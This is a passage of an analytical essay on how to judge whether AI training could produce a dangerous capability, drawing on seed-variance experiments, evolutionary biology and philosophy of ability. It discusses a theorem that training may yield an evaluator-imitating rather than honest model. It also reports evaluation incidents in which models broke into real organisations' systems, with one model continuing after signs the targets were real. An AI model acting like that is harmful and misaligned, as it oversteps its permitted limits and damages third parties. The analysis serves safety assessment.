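The average score rises smoothly with model size, but each run scores either 5% or 90%. At the second size, the average is 30.5% because 3 runs in 10 score 90% and the other 7 score 5%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and another developer using the same recipe may see it at a different size. In about a quarter of such series, one model would have the skill and a larger one would lack it.

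A single failure at the second size is therefore weak evidence about the next run, which still has a 30% chance of success. Even three failures in a row would be unsurprising. One failed run is evidence only against the hypothesis that success is very likely.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they measured how much probability each model gave to the correct digits, which changes smoothly as a model improves. They used this measure because some sceptics attribute sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, under which a model that gets 39 of 40 digits right scores zero. Ordinary training error formed a single smooth cluster across 80 runs of a language model, so a developer who tracks only that error may not notice which group a run belongs to.

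Some failures in this experiment seem to have come from limited capacity rather than bad luck. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. Single-layer models failed on longer sums at every width tested, although they added numbers of familiar length perfectly. Two hundred failures don't prove that no suitable weights exist, but such a sharp boundary suggests that the skill requires a minimum capacity. Above that minimum, whether a model learned the skill depended on the run. One failed model from each side of the boundary would therefore show the same result, even though the smaller model may have lacked the capacity to learn the skill and the larger one had an unlucky run.

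Zhao and colleagues could not afford hundreds of full pretraining runs, so they approximated them. They made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, by replacing its last attention layer and output layer with different random values, then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 5% of the data, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around the guessing rate or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%. The skill was modest, mainly giving an answer in the required form, and the versions shared most of their weights at the start. Still, the experiment shows that with more relevant data or a larger model, training can reliably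 produce a skill that it otherwise produces only in some runs.

Training runs of larger models do not always produce more similar results. In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a superficial one. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, and mostly followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the superficial rule.

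Success can also be much rarer than 3 in 10. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine simple lookup operations. Most failed on new combinations, but a small number generalised well. A researcher who trained only ten of these networks could easily have concluded that the architecture was incapable of generalising to new combinations.

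### When a skill arrives

Even when every run eventually acquires a skill, the timing can be random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs at each of the same five Pythia sizes. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some small models never learned it, depending on the seed. Every run at 160 million and 410 million weights learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Each test used a single prompt, so the results concern narrow skills.

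The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues recorded which earlier tokens each attention head attended to in the checkpoint just after the jump. They then imposed these attention patterns on the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. With the patterns of 16 heads in place, the older checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. Its failure on the task did not show that it lacked only a few attention patterns.

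The researchers found similar randomness in a version of the parity problem where each output bit depends on three of 16 input bits. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits at different times and in different orders. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct positions, the model learned the whole task almost immediately. As with the intermediate labels for parity, someone who already knew the solution could remove most of the randomness.

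### The volume hypothesis

There is a rival account on which the path hardly matters. Imagine choosing a network's weights at random and keeping only the choices that fit the training data. Some of the surviving functions correspond to a large volume of weight space and others to a tiny one. On the volume hypothesis, gradient training finds each function about as often as this random procedure would. If V(f) is the probability that random weights compute function f, then

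P(training ends at f) ≈ V(f) / Σ V(g),

where the sum covers every function g that fits the data.

Mingard and colleagues tested this on small networks and simple data. They estimated how often random weights that fit the training examples would produce particular functions, and found that this correlated closely with how often gradient training produced them. Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew random weights until a small network classified a few training images correctly. Such networks did about as well on new images as networks trained in the usual way. If random guessing generalises this well, the particular path that gradients take cannot be the main explanation for generalisation.

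Some regularities in language models also count against strong path dependence. Van der Wal and colleagues report that core abilities begin to form at around step 1,000 across model sizes and seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a phase of training in which models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. This dip appeared in all nine runs, whether the researchers changed the whole seed, only the data order or only the starting weights. Its depth varied, with accuracy falling to 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another.

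Differences between reruns are consistent with the volume hypothesis. If two functions fit the data and one has 70% of the volume, the hypothesis predicts that about 70% of reruns will produce that function and about 30% the other. The volume hypothesis differs from path dependence on whether the order of events in training matters when the final data is the same.

The formula is much harder to defend for large models. It can't be tested directly, because nobody can keep drawing random weights until a network predicts a library of text. It also covers only functions that fit all the training data, and developers usually stop pretraining long before a model does. The formula therefore predicts which solution training will reach only if training reaches one, which can be far from guaranteed. On parity, for example, success can depend on the order of the training examples.

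Hebbar and Hubinger raise the related objection that training may find one solution much more easily than another, because it needs a path to each, and features that develop faster can remove the signal that a slower path depends on. In a footnote, one of them also mostly rejects the conclusions people draw from the work on random sampling.

Even if the volume hypothesis is entirely correct, the absence of a dangerous capability from every rerun of a training recipe is good evidence that the capability is improbable under that recipe, but poor evidence that training could never produce it. Suppose that only one random start in 10^15 led to a model with some skill. Reruns of the recipe would then almost certainly all produce models without it. But choosing one outcome in 10^15 takes only about 50 yes-or-no decisions, since 2^50 ≈ 10^15, and a developer who changes the data or adds a penalty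 for the first hundred steps may in effect make many more than that.

### When training cannot tell two models apart

Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example accurately. A model that reports whether the code is correct would get every training example right, and so would a model that predicts what the engineer would say. The two models differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training strategy indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either one.

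Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy could output any model that performs optimally in training, it may output one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Because the evaluator is always right in training, the imitator gives the same answers there as an honest model, so it is also optimal.

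The theorem implies only that training cannot be certain to produce an honest model. Despite the paper's title, an honest model could still be reachable, and even likely. A process that produced honest models in 999 runs out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for an evaluator whose mistakes during training are predictable. In that case, every model that performs optimally is an imitator, because imitation earns more reward than honesty.

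*Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* uses "inductive bias" to mean whatever determines which of several equally high-scoring models training produces. Path dependence and the volume hypothesis are two accounts of that bias. Among the 100 copies of BERT, for example, relying on shared words and taking account of grammar led to almost the same score on the standard examples, and the random choices in each run determined how far a copy leaned towards either approach.

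The same reasoning applies to a skill that no one rewards or checks. If two models pass every check a developer applies, and only one of them could carry out an intrusion, the developer's account of the training process gives no reason to expect the one that couldn't. Another check removes the indifference only between models that respond to it differently. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a strategy that is not indifferent because it keeps training until the model passes a capability threshold. It will not output a model below the threshold, but it may output any model above it.

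### Order, resets and the choice of checkpoint

Random choices shape a model as well as deliberate ones, and the early ones seem to have the largest effect. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an initial "chaotic" phase of training, even an extremely small change to the weights reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect fades quickly as training goes on. However, models with different weights can still have the same skills. Later choices can also matter, since the BERT copies diverged on the harder test even though they shared all their pretraining.

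The demonstrations a model learns from can still affect its performance after later reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a 7-billion-weight model learned to use image tools from one of two sets of demonstrations, then went through identical reinforcement learning, with 32 updates of five attempts at 512 questions. Over three seeds, the models trained on one set averaged 69.6% and those trained on the other 67.5%, and the first set led every time. If the demonstrations made no difference, one set or the other would still lead all three comparisons a quarter of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Longer reinforcement learning might also have closed the gap.

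Resetting the reference model extends what later training can reach, because changes made before the reset no longer incur a penalty. With a penalty strength β of 1, a single round multiplies the relative probability of the response that was a million times rarer than its rival, but earned 1 more unit of reward, by only e, or about 2.7. After 14 rounds, each solved exactly and followed by a reset, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the rare response becomes more likely than its rival. An assessor who knew only the penalty strength would greatly underestimate how far the model could move.

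Developers also choose which runs and checkpoints to keep. If 3 in 10 runs acquire a skill, a developer who trains ten models and keeps the one best at it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of releasing a model with the skill. If the developer chooses by an overall score unrelated to the skill, the chance stays at 30%. When the developer stops training also matters, because a skill can appear between one checkpoint and the next. In the Pythia runs, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training, so a test that doesn't find a skill at one checkpoint could be out of date after less than 1% of the run.

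## How evolutionary biologists separate the impossible from the unlikely

Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times to see how often it acquires a skill. But the history of life has happened only once, so biologists need other evidence to decide whether a missing form of organism is impossible or just never evolved. Weber's two elephants show the difference. The flying one is physically impossible because weight grows faster with size than strength does. *Developmental Channeling and Evolutionary Dappling* (Ramsey and Villegas, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a person scaled up to twice the height would be about four times as strong but eight times as heavy, and so could jump no further than before.

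A feathered elephant would break no law of physics. Hair and feathers probably arose from the same structures in a distant common ancestor, and the mammal lineage later evolved hair. To get feathers, elephants would have to reverse that change and then repeat, almost exactly, the changes that produced feathers in dinosaurs. Weber calls this "unlikely in the extreme" and therefore biologically impossible. In the terms used for training, a feathered elephant is improbable along the path, unlike a flying elephant, which is unreachable in principle.

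### Forms that never arise and forms that do not survive

Known vertebrates have no limbs, two limbs or four. A vertebrate with six might move so badly that natural selection would quickly eliminate it. Or vertebrate embryos may never develop a third pair of limbs, leaving selection nothing to eliminate. Either possibility would explain why the fossil record contains no six-limbed vertebrates, and Ramsey and Villegas warn against explaining their absence by an imagined disadvantage.

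Developmental constraints are limits on what embryos produce. Brigandt notes in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* that if development cannot generate a variant, it makes no difference how strongly selection would have favoured it. He also describes how the philosopher Ron Amundson distinguishes two senses of "constraint". One is a constraint on adaptation. Biologists who study adaptation often calculate the best possible form of a trait, and they may infer this kind of constraint if the real trait falls short. The method can detect a constraint only through a shortfall, so it gives them no reason to examine development when a trait matches the calculated optimum.

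Amundson's other sense, constraint on form, concerns how development shapes the variants that arise. It applies even to perfectly adapted traits, since selection acted only on the variants that development produced. An influential 1985 paper defined developmental constraint as any "bias on the production of variant phenotypes" (a phenotype is an organism's observable form). This definition covers both variants that development rarely produces and those it never produces, so "constraint", like "could not" in claims about training, can mean that something is either unlikely or impossible.

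Ramsey and Villegas compare the missing forms to chess positions. If White could start by moving any piece to any empty square, there would be 512 possible first moves, but the rules allow only 20. Some positions can never arise in legal play, such as one with a white pawn on White's own back row. Other positions are possible but hardly ever occur, such as one with both kings in the middle of the board after ten moves. A database of a million games might contain neither position, so only someone who knows the rules can tell which one is impossible.

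### Possibility as distance from an existing genome

For organisms, the closest equivalent to a starting position is an existing genome. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a "Library of Mendel" containing every genome that could be written in the four letters of DNA. According to Weber, Dennett considers something biologically possible if it is the product of an accessible genome or a feature of such a product. Accessibility depends on the starting genome, so what is possible for a bird may not be possible for an elephant. Possibility also comes in degrees, because some genomes are easier to reach than others.

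Dennett did not specify what makes one genome accessible from another. In 2017, Max Huber proposed measuring this by the fewest edits needed to turn one string of letters into another. Turning GGCTTC into AACTTC, for example, takes two substitutions. The fewer the edits, the more possible the new genome is relative to the old one. The measure can also weight edits differently, for instance by giving more weight to a change that no known biological mechanism makes.

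Enough edits can turn any string into any other, so every genome in the library is accessible to some degree from every other. Only the distance between genomes distinguishes the more accessible from the less accessible. The same problem arises with language models, and Li and Liu addressed it with accessible support.

Weber accepts that edit distance may capture some sense of biological possibility, but argues that it is not the sense biologists need when they study evolvability, a lineage's capacity to evolve. His main objection is that it compares sequences, not the organisms they produce. Two healthy forms may be a few letters apart, but if every short path between them passes through a form that cannot survive, evolution will not take any of them. Edit distance is also the same in both directions, while many evolutionary changes are much easier to make than to undo.

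### How a small RNA molecule changes shape

Weber develops an alternative from a case in which biologists can compute the form that each genome produces. RNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. Some letters bind to each other, so the chain folds into a shape with stems and loops, and the molecule's function depends largely on this shape. The sequence corresponds to the genome and the shape to the organism. Even short chains have so many possible sequences that researchers can map only a small part of them. A collection with one molecule of every 79-letter sequence would weigh more than the Earth.

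The model, which Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster developed in the 1990s, works as follows:

1. Take a sequence that folds into shape *a*. With 79 letters, it has 3 × 79 = 237 variants that differ from it in exactly one letter.
2. Compute the shape of each variant. Those that still fold into *a* are neutral neighbours. They keep their function, so selection has no reason to eliminate them.
3. Repeat this for every neutral neighbour. The linked sequences form a neutral network, which can extend a long way from the starting sequence.
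4. Find the places where one more change produces a different shape, *b*.

A population of these molecules may start many mutations away from any sequence with shape *b*. But it can drift through the network for generations, with every molecule still working, until it reaches a sequence one mutation away from *b*. Schultes and Bartel found such paths in real molecules. They designed a sequence about halfway between two unrelated RNAs that speed up different chemical reactions. It did both jobs poorly. A few mutations away, they found two sequences that each did one job well, and from these they traced paths of about 40 steps back to the two original molecules without losing activity on the way. Fontana describes the experiment in the article from which Weber takes his diagrams.

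In this model, how accessible one network is from another depends on the share of the first network's border that touches the second. Suppose that 2,000 one-letter changes connect the network of *a* with that of *b*. If 10,000 one-letter changes lead out of *a*'s network, then 20% of random exits from *a* lead to *b*. If *b*'s network is far larger and has 10 million exits, only 0.02% of them lead to *a*. The shared border is the same in both directions, but the move from *a* to *b* is a thousand times more likely than the return. Weber's illustration is the canton of Geneva, which has about 150 km of border with France and 4 km with the rest of Switzerland. Someone who leaves Geneva at a random point will almost certainly end up in France, but few people who leave France at a random point will end up in Geneva.

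Fontana and Schuster counted a shape as near to *a* if random mutation was likely enough to reach it from *a*. How likely is enough depends on the mutation rate, the size of the population and the time available. Suppose that a molecule has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing from *a* to *b* each time it is copied, in a population of a million. The chance that this happens at least once in T generations is about

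1 − exp(−T/1,000),

which is 1% for 10 generations, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. A population a hundred times larger would need a hundredth of the time. Weber concedes that with enough time, molecules or mutations, any RNA shape could evolve from any other. When biologists call a shape inaccessible, they mean that real populations are too unlikely to reach it under the conditions they actually face.

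### Whether possibility is only probability

This concession makes it natural to ask whether biologists need a notion of possibility at all. Rachael Brown (2014) defines evolvability as a probability,

E = Pr_{x,b}(F_t),

the chance that a set of features F arises by time t, given a population x in an environment b. Weber replies that biologists often treat evolvability as a matter of passing a threshold, and asks why they would talk about possibility if they cared only about how likely a change is. He doesn't think the two accounts exclude each other.

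This reply is weak on its own. Weber's threshold is a cut-off on likelihood, and anyone who knows Brown's probability can apply any cut-off to it, while someone who knows only that a change is "possible" cannot recover the probability. A better reason to keep the idea of accessibility is that a single probability does not show what would happen under other conditions. Suppose two populations each have a one-in-a-million chance of evolving some trait. The first needs one rare mutation, and the second needs five in the same cell at once, because every intermediate form dies. If the mutation rate rises tenfold, the first population's chance rises tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, but the second's rises by a factor of 10⁵, to about 1 in 10. Brown's formula would also give the right answer for the new conditions, but only a biologist who knew the available paths could calculate it.

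### Eighteen orders out of 120

In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues counted such paths for a real bacterial gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Five mutations in the gene together raise resistance to one of these drugs about 100,000-fold. If the mutations arrive one at a time, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. In 102 of these, at least one step did not increase resistance, so selection for resistance would not have favoured that step. Only 18 orders increased resistance at every step, and many of those were very unlikely to occur.

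This happened because four of the five mutations helped only in some combinations with the others. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on another, and it can rule out paths quickly. If mutation A helps only when B is already present, half of the 120 orders fail. A second such condition between two of the other mutations leaves 30. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* makes the general point that without epistasis that affects fitness, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones, and the order of events would have no lasting importance.

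The result limits the paths evolution can take to the resistant enzyme, but one open order of mutations is enough to reach it. The count also leaves out detours, in which a sixth mutation arises and later disappears, and lucky cases in which a population passes through a useless intermediate. A molecular biologist can skip all these paths by building the gene with all five mutations directly.

### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

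The best-known experiment on evolutionary paths began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. His laboratory has moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium every day since. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in the medium, which also contains about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. It has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is active only without oxygen.

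In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that one of 12 *E. coli* populations had evolved the ability to use citrate by about 31,500 generations. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) traced the ability to a mutation that duplicated a stretch of DNA, putting a copy of *citT* next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the trait after 30 years, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

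One explanation was that the duplication was very rare. Another was that it had become likely, or useful, only after earlier mutations. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so the researchers could restart the population from different points in its history. As Blount (2018) recalls in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had proposed replaying the history of life this way as a thought experiment, and thought nobody could ever do it.

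Blount, Borland and Lenski found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the trait, and the researchers concluded that at least one mutation by generation 20,000 had raised the chance of evolving it. Such a mutation, which they call potentiating, may have no visible effect of its own, so a biologist who measured only growth on citrate would have seen no difference between populations with and without it.

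The later paper *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* suggests that the population had adapted early on to feed on acetate that other cells released. This altered its metabolism, so access to citrate, which had been harmful, became slightly beneficial. Mutations with large benefits also seem to have become rarer by then, so the first weak citrate users faced less competition from cells with other improvements. Stronger variants had evolved by generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold.

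### How quickly the same ancestor can do it

If none of 8.4 trillion cells shows a trait, the chance per cell under the test conditions is very probably below about 1 in 3 trillion. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) changed the conditions. In some flasks citrate was the only food, so only a mutant that could use it could grow. In others the researchers added a little glucose or glycerol, but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily. The cells used up the other food overnight and then had only citrate for days.

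Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within about 12 generations. They grew Lenski's ancestral strain in 12 flasks at his citrate concentration, and 6 produced citrate users within nine weeks, or roughly 60 generations, though only with the weak form of the trait. K-12, a different laboratory strain, produced citrate users in 15 of 16 flasks under the same conditions. The sequenced K-12 mutants had the same class of mutation as Lenski's citrate users.

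When the researchers deleted *citT* from the starting strain, no flask ever produced bacteria that could use citrate. They also deleted *dctA*, the gene for a protein that recovers succinate, a compound that cells give up in exchange for citrate. No strain without *dctA* evolved this ability within nine weeks of weekly transfers, but one did after 134 days in a flask with only citrate. Someone who had ended the study at nine weeks might have concluded that bacteria without *dctA* cannot evolve the trait.

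Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity in Lenski's flasks "was an artifact of the experimental conditions". In their commentary *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) suggested that intermittent selection may have caused the delay. Bacteria often gain extra copies of a gene and lose them again. Extra copies of *citT* may help once the glucose has run out, but daily transfers soon bring fresh glucose, and cells without the extra copies regain the advantage. With a week between transfers, cells with extra copies have time to multiply, so one of them is more likely to acquire the lasting mutation.

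Minnich and Hovde (2025) add in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's choice of strain mattered. His bacteria have a defective control gene, so they cannot recover the succinate they lose until a further mutation gets around the defect. They think all 12 populations would probably have evolved the trait quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. They estimate the combined probability of both mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, note that Lenski's experiment had produced about 10¹⁴ cells by then, and conclude that earlier mutations need not have been involved.

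This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because the trait did not arrive in one step. Weak citrate users appeared first, and stronger ones evolved from them. The estimate also does not explain why later samples did better in the replays than earlier ones under the same conditions. Minnich and Hovde report that Lenski and others consider the fast experiments irrelevant to how the trait arose under daily transfers.

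The replays kept the conditions and changed the starting point, which showed that history mattered. Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept Lenski's ancestor in some flasks and changed the conditions, which showed that the ancestor could evolve at least the weak trait without 20,000 generations of preparation. These results don't contradict each other. Part of the dispute is over the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that it can mean either an unlikely event or one that depends on an earlier event. Taylor's news report on the 2016 dispute, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, presents the disagreement as more about semantics than science. But the choice of words affects what people expect. A biologist who took the 8.4 trillion failures as a fact about *E. coli* in general would have been wrong,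 because the bacteria evolved at least the weak trait within nine weeks when the transfer schedule changed.

### What carries over to training

Training also needs a path on which each step is kept. A gradient update has to reduce the error or raise the reward, or at least not undo earlier gains, and the developer has to keep the resulting model. Hidden parity with ten secret positions is hard to learn because partial progress brings no benefit, which is also why 102 of the 120 mutation orders are inaccessible. Rewarding each correct step makes the path accessible, much as a mutation that raises resistance by itself does.

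The threshold between accessible and inaccessible outcomes depends on population size and time in evolution, and on the number of attempts, updates and training runs in AI training.

Like a bacterium with potentiating mutations, a model may be closer to gaining an ability than its test results show. Two models may fail a test with the same score, although one needs far less additional training to pass. A Pythia checkpoint saved just before a skill appeared is an example. To detect the difference, an assessor has to train the models further, much as Lenski's group restarted frozen bacteria.

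Other parts of the comparison fail, mostly in ways that make capabilities easier to reach through training than traits are through evolution. Unlike natural selection, developers can work toward a distant result by adding demonstrations to the data, setting intermediate goals and changing those goals when progress stops. They can also keep training a model that has temporarily become worse, whereas an organism that cannot survive leaves no descendants.

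Copying matters most once a capability has appeared somewhere. Van Hofwegen and colleagues used a virus to carry DNA from a citrate-using mutant into ordinary K-12 bacteria, and within four days the culture was growing on citrate. The recipients had not gone through any of the selection that produced the mutant. A developer can transfer a model's capability far more easily, by copying its weights or training another model on its outputs. Once one model has the capability, the low probability of that first success is little help in predicting how soon others will have it.

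Biologists also have better grounds for confidence that elephants won't evolve feathers than AI researchers have that training won't produce an unlikely capability. Mammals have evolved for millions of years under rules of heredity and development that changed slowly, and nobody was trying to give them feathers. Training methods change within months, and a developer, or anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, may be working towards a capability that seemed improbable.

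## What philosophers mean by ability, opportunity and a close possibility

Whether someone who tries to produce a dangerous capability succeeds depends partly on the model and partly on what else is available, such as a network connection, a few demonstrations or a copy of the weights. The word "can" covers both. Philosophers have distinguished its meanings, mostly with people in mind, and many of their distinctions also apply to AI models.

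### A pianist without a piano

A concert pianist stranded on an island without a piano can play the piano in one sense but not in another. Her training still gives her what philosophers call the general ability to play. She lacks the specific ability, which also requires the opportunity to play there and then, with a piano in front of her and nothing stopping her. Someone who never learned lacks even the general ability, so giving them a piano would not enable them to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the similar example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet.

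Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On John Maier's view, to have a general ability is to have the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. Maier's view fits how testers work, since they observe a model only in particular circumstances and have to infer what it can do in others.

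Simon Kittle calls an ability local if the agent can exercise it only in a few kinds of situation. For example, a tennis player might be able to serve only in still air on a good court. OpenAI's models solved AISI's Zero Energy range with no human defenders watching, so this is direct evidence only of a fairly local ability.

### An opportunity that nobody intended

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had mistakenly been given an opportunity to break into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into an outside organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total.

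The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a sealed environment, and they were told they had no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic disclosed the incidents days after OpenAI announced that its own models had hacked another company.

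These incidents required an open connection but no further training. Because the environment was not sealed, it would have been wrong to argue before the review that the models were in a sealed environment and so could not harm an outside company. That argument would have been about the models' opportunity, not their ability.

The models also differed in what they did once they had signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Still, the cases show that harm depends on what a model attempts as well as on its ability and opportunity.

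### Permission and real opportunity

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made opportunity central to his capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be. The law may allow everyone to attend university, but someone who cannot pay the fees, or who has to look after a relative all day, has no real opportunity to go. Owning the right resource may not be enough either. Sen's example is a bicycle, which does not help someone get around if a disability prevents them from riding it. How much a bicycle helps also depends on the roads and on social customs.

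In Sen's sense, a "capability" combines ability and opportunity, so the stranded pianist lacks the capability to play. In AI testing, the word usually refers to what a model can do when testers supply the tools, which is closer to a general ability.

Sen's contrast between formal permission and real opportunity applies to AI in two ways. First, a real opportunity can remain despite a prohibition. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection gave them a real opportunity to reach outside systems. Second, permission alone may not give people a real opportunity. A developer may publish a model's weights and allow anyone to train it further, but most people have neither the hardware nor the expertise. They gain a real opportunity only when they can rent the hardware cheaply and someone publishes easy-to-use software. An assessment of published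 weights can therefore become out of date even if the weights stay the same.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

The best-known theory of ability, the conditional analysis, defines it in terms of trying:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

David Hume described human liberty in similar terms in 1748. The analysis gives the right answer in most everyday cases. For example, the pianist would play if she sat down at a piano and tried, and someone who had never learned would not.

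Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one from a bowl, he would succeed, because nothing physical stops him. But he is unable to make that choice. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one, though he seems unable to.

The analysis can also deny an ability that someone has. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she is surely able to hole putts like that one. A defender can reply that the analysis concerns only specific abilities, and that she lacked the specific ability on this occasion. This may answer the golf example, but not the one about the sweets.

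Both problems arise for AI models. Claude Mythos Preview failed 7 of its first 10 attempts at AISI's 32-step intrusion, but none of those failures alone showed that it lacked the ability. The case of the sweets resembles a model that might succeed at an intrusion if it tried, but that developers have trained so thoroughly to refuse that no prompt can get it to try.

Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues propose an amendment under which an agent is able to do A if some action is practically available to her and she would do A if she tried that action. Taking a red sweet is practically available to most people but not to Lehrer's man, though the amendment doesn't explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a gap, because "practically available" already seems to mean something like "within the agent's ability".

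Other philosophers compare abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it, because the foam masks the disposition. Philosophers also imagine a glass that is fragile now but would turn to steel just before a blow landed, so striking it would never break it. A filter that blocks every harmful output from a model works like the foam. A service that passes suspicious requests to a weaker model is more like the glass that turns to steel. In both cases the original weights are as capable as before, and anyone who obtains them can use them without the protection.

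Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that this approach shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Jaster has since proposed a simpler test, on which an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. The golfer can therefore miss one putt and still have the ability to make it. This test is close to the definition of a capability as success that is reliable enough to matter, and both require someone to decide how reliable is enough.

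### One success in 10,000 attempts

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted the conditional analysis to machine-learning models. They say a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds over many instances of the task when it tries. By "trying" they mean that the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, and they don't assume that the model has intentions.

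They suggest a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". If an earlier instruction told the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer is still correct but does not change with the numbers, so it is no evidence that the model can add. Memorised answers fail in a similar way, because the model is right only on questions it has already seen.

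Suppose a model breaks into a test network once in 10,000 runs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this figure alone does not determine whether the model has the ability, because refusals do not count as failures. If the model refused 9,999 times and tried once, it succeeded on its only attempt, which is far too little evidence to establish reliability. Testers would need to find a prompt that made it try more often.

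If the model tried all 10,000 times, it lacks the ability under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin hold that a lucky success doesn't show that the model has an ability, just as it wouldn't for a program that chose its tokens at random. Anthony Kenny makes the same point with a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. Testers could still find a better prompt that lets the model succeed reliably, and they would then have to say that it had the ability all along.

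The result would mean something different again if each of the 10,000 attempts had targeted a different network. The model might break into one network every time testers repeated the attempt, and never into any other. It could then have a narrow ability, or it might have memorised a solution to that network from its training data.

Wang and colleagues define their boundaries numerically instead. They treat a success rate close to zero as statistical impossibility, and a rate above a chosen threshold as a stable capability rather than a lucky guess. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall in between unless the threshold were extremely low, but a model with that rate would fail all 128 attempts in their test about 99% of the time.

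An attacker may not care whether the model itself has the ability, because a program that runs the model 50,000 times has a more than 99% chance of at least one break-in. Harding and Sharadin say that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model. Here the combination has an ability that the original model lacks. Harding and Sharadin also accept that the required reliability depends on the task, and that for some harmful outputs, even one situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern.

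In another of Kenny's examples, he can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, but he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one, because he cannot see the faces. Similarly, a model might be able to break into at least one of a thousand companies without being able to break into any particular company that a user names. This should reassure each company somewhat, but not a government responsible for all of them nearly as much, because the model could still break into one.

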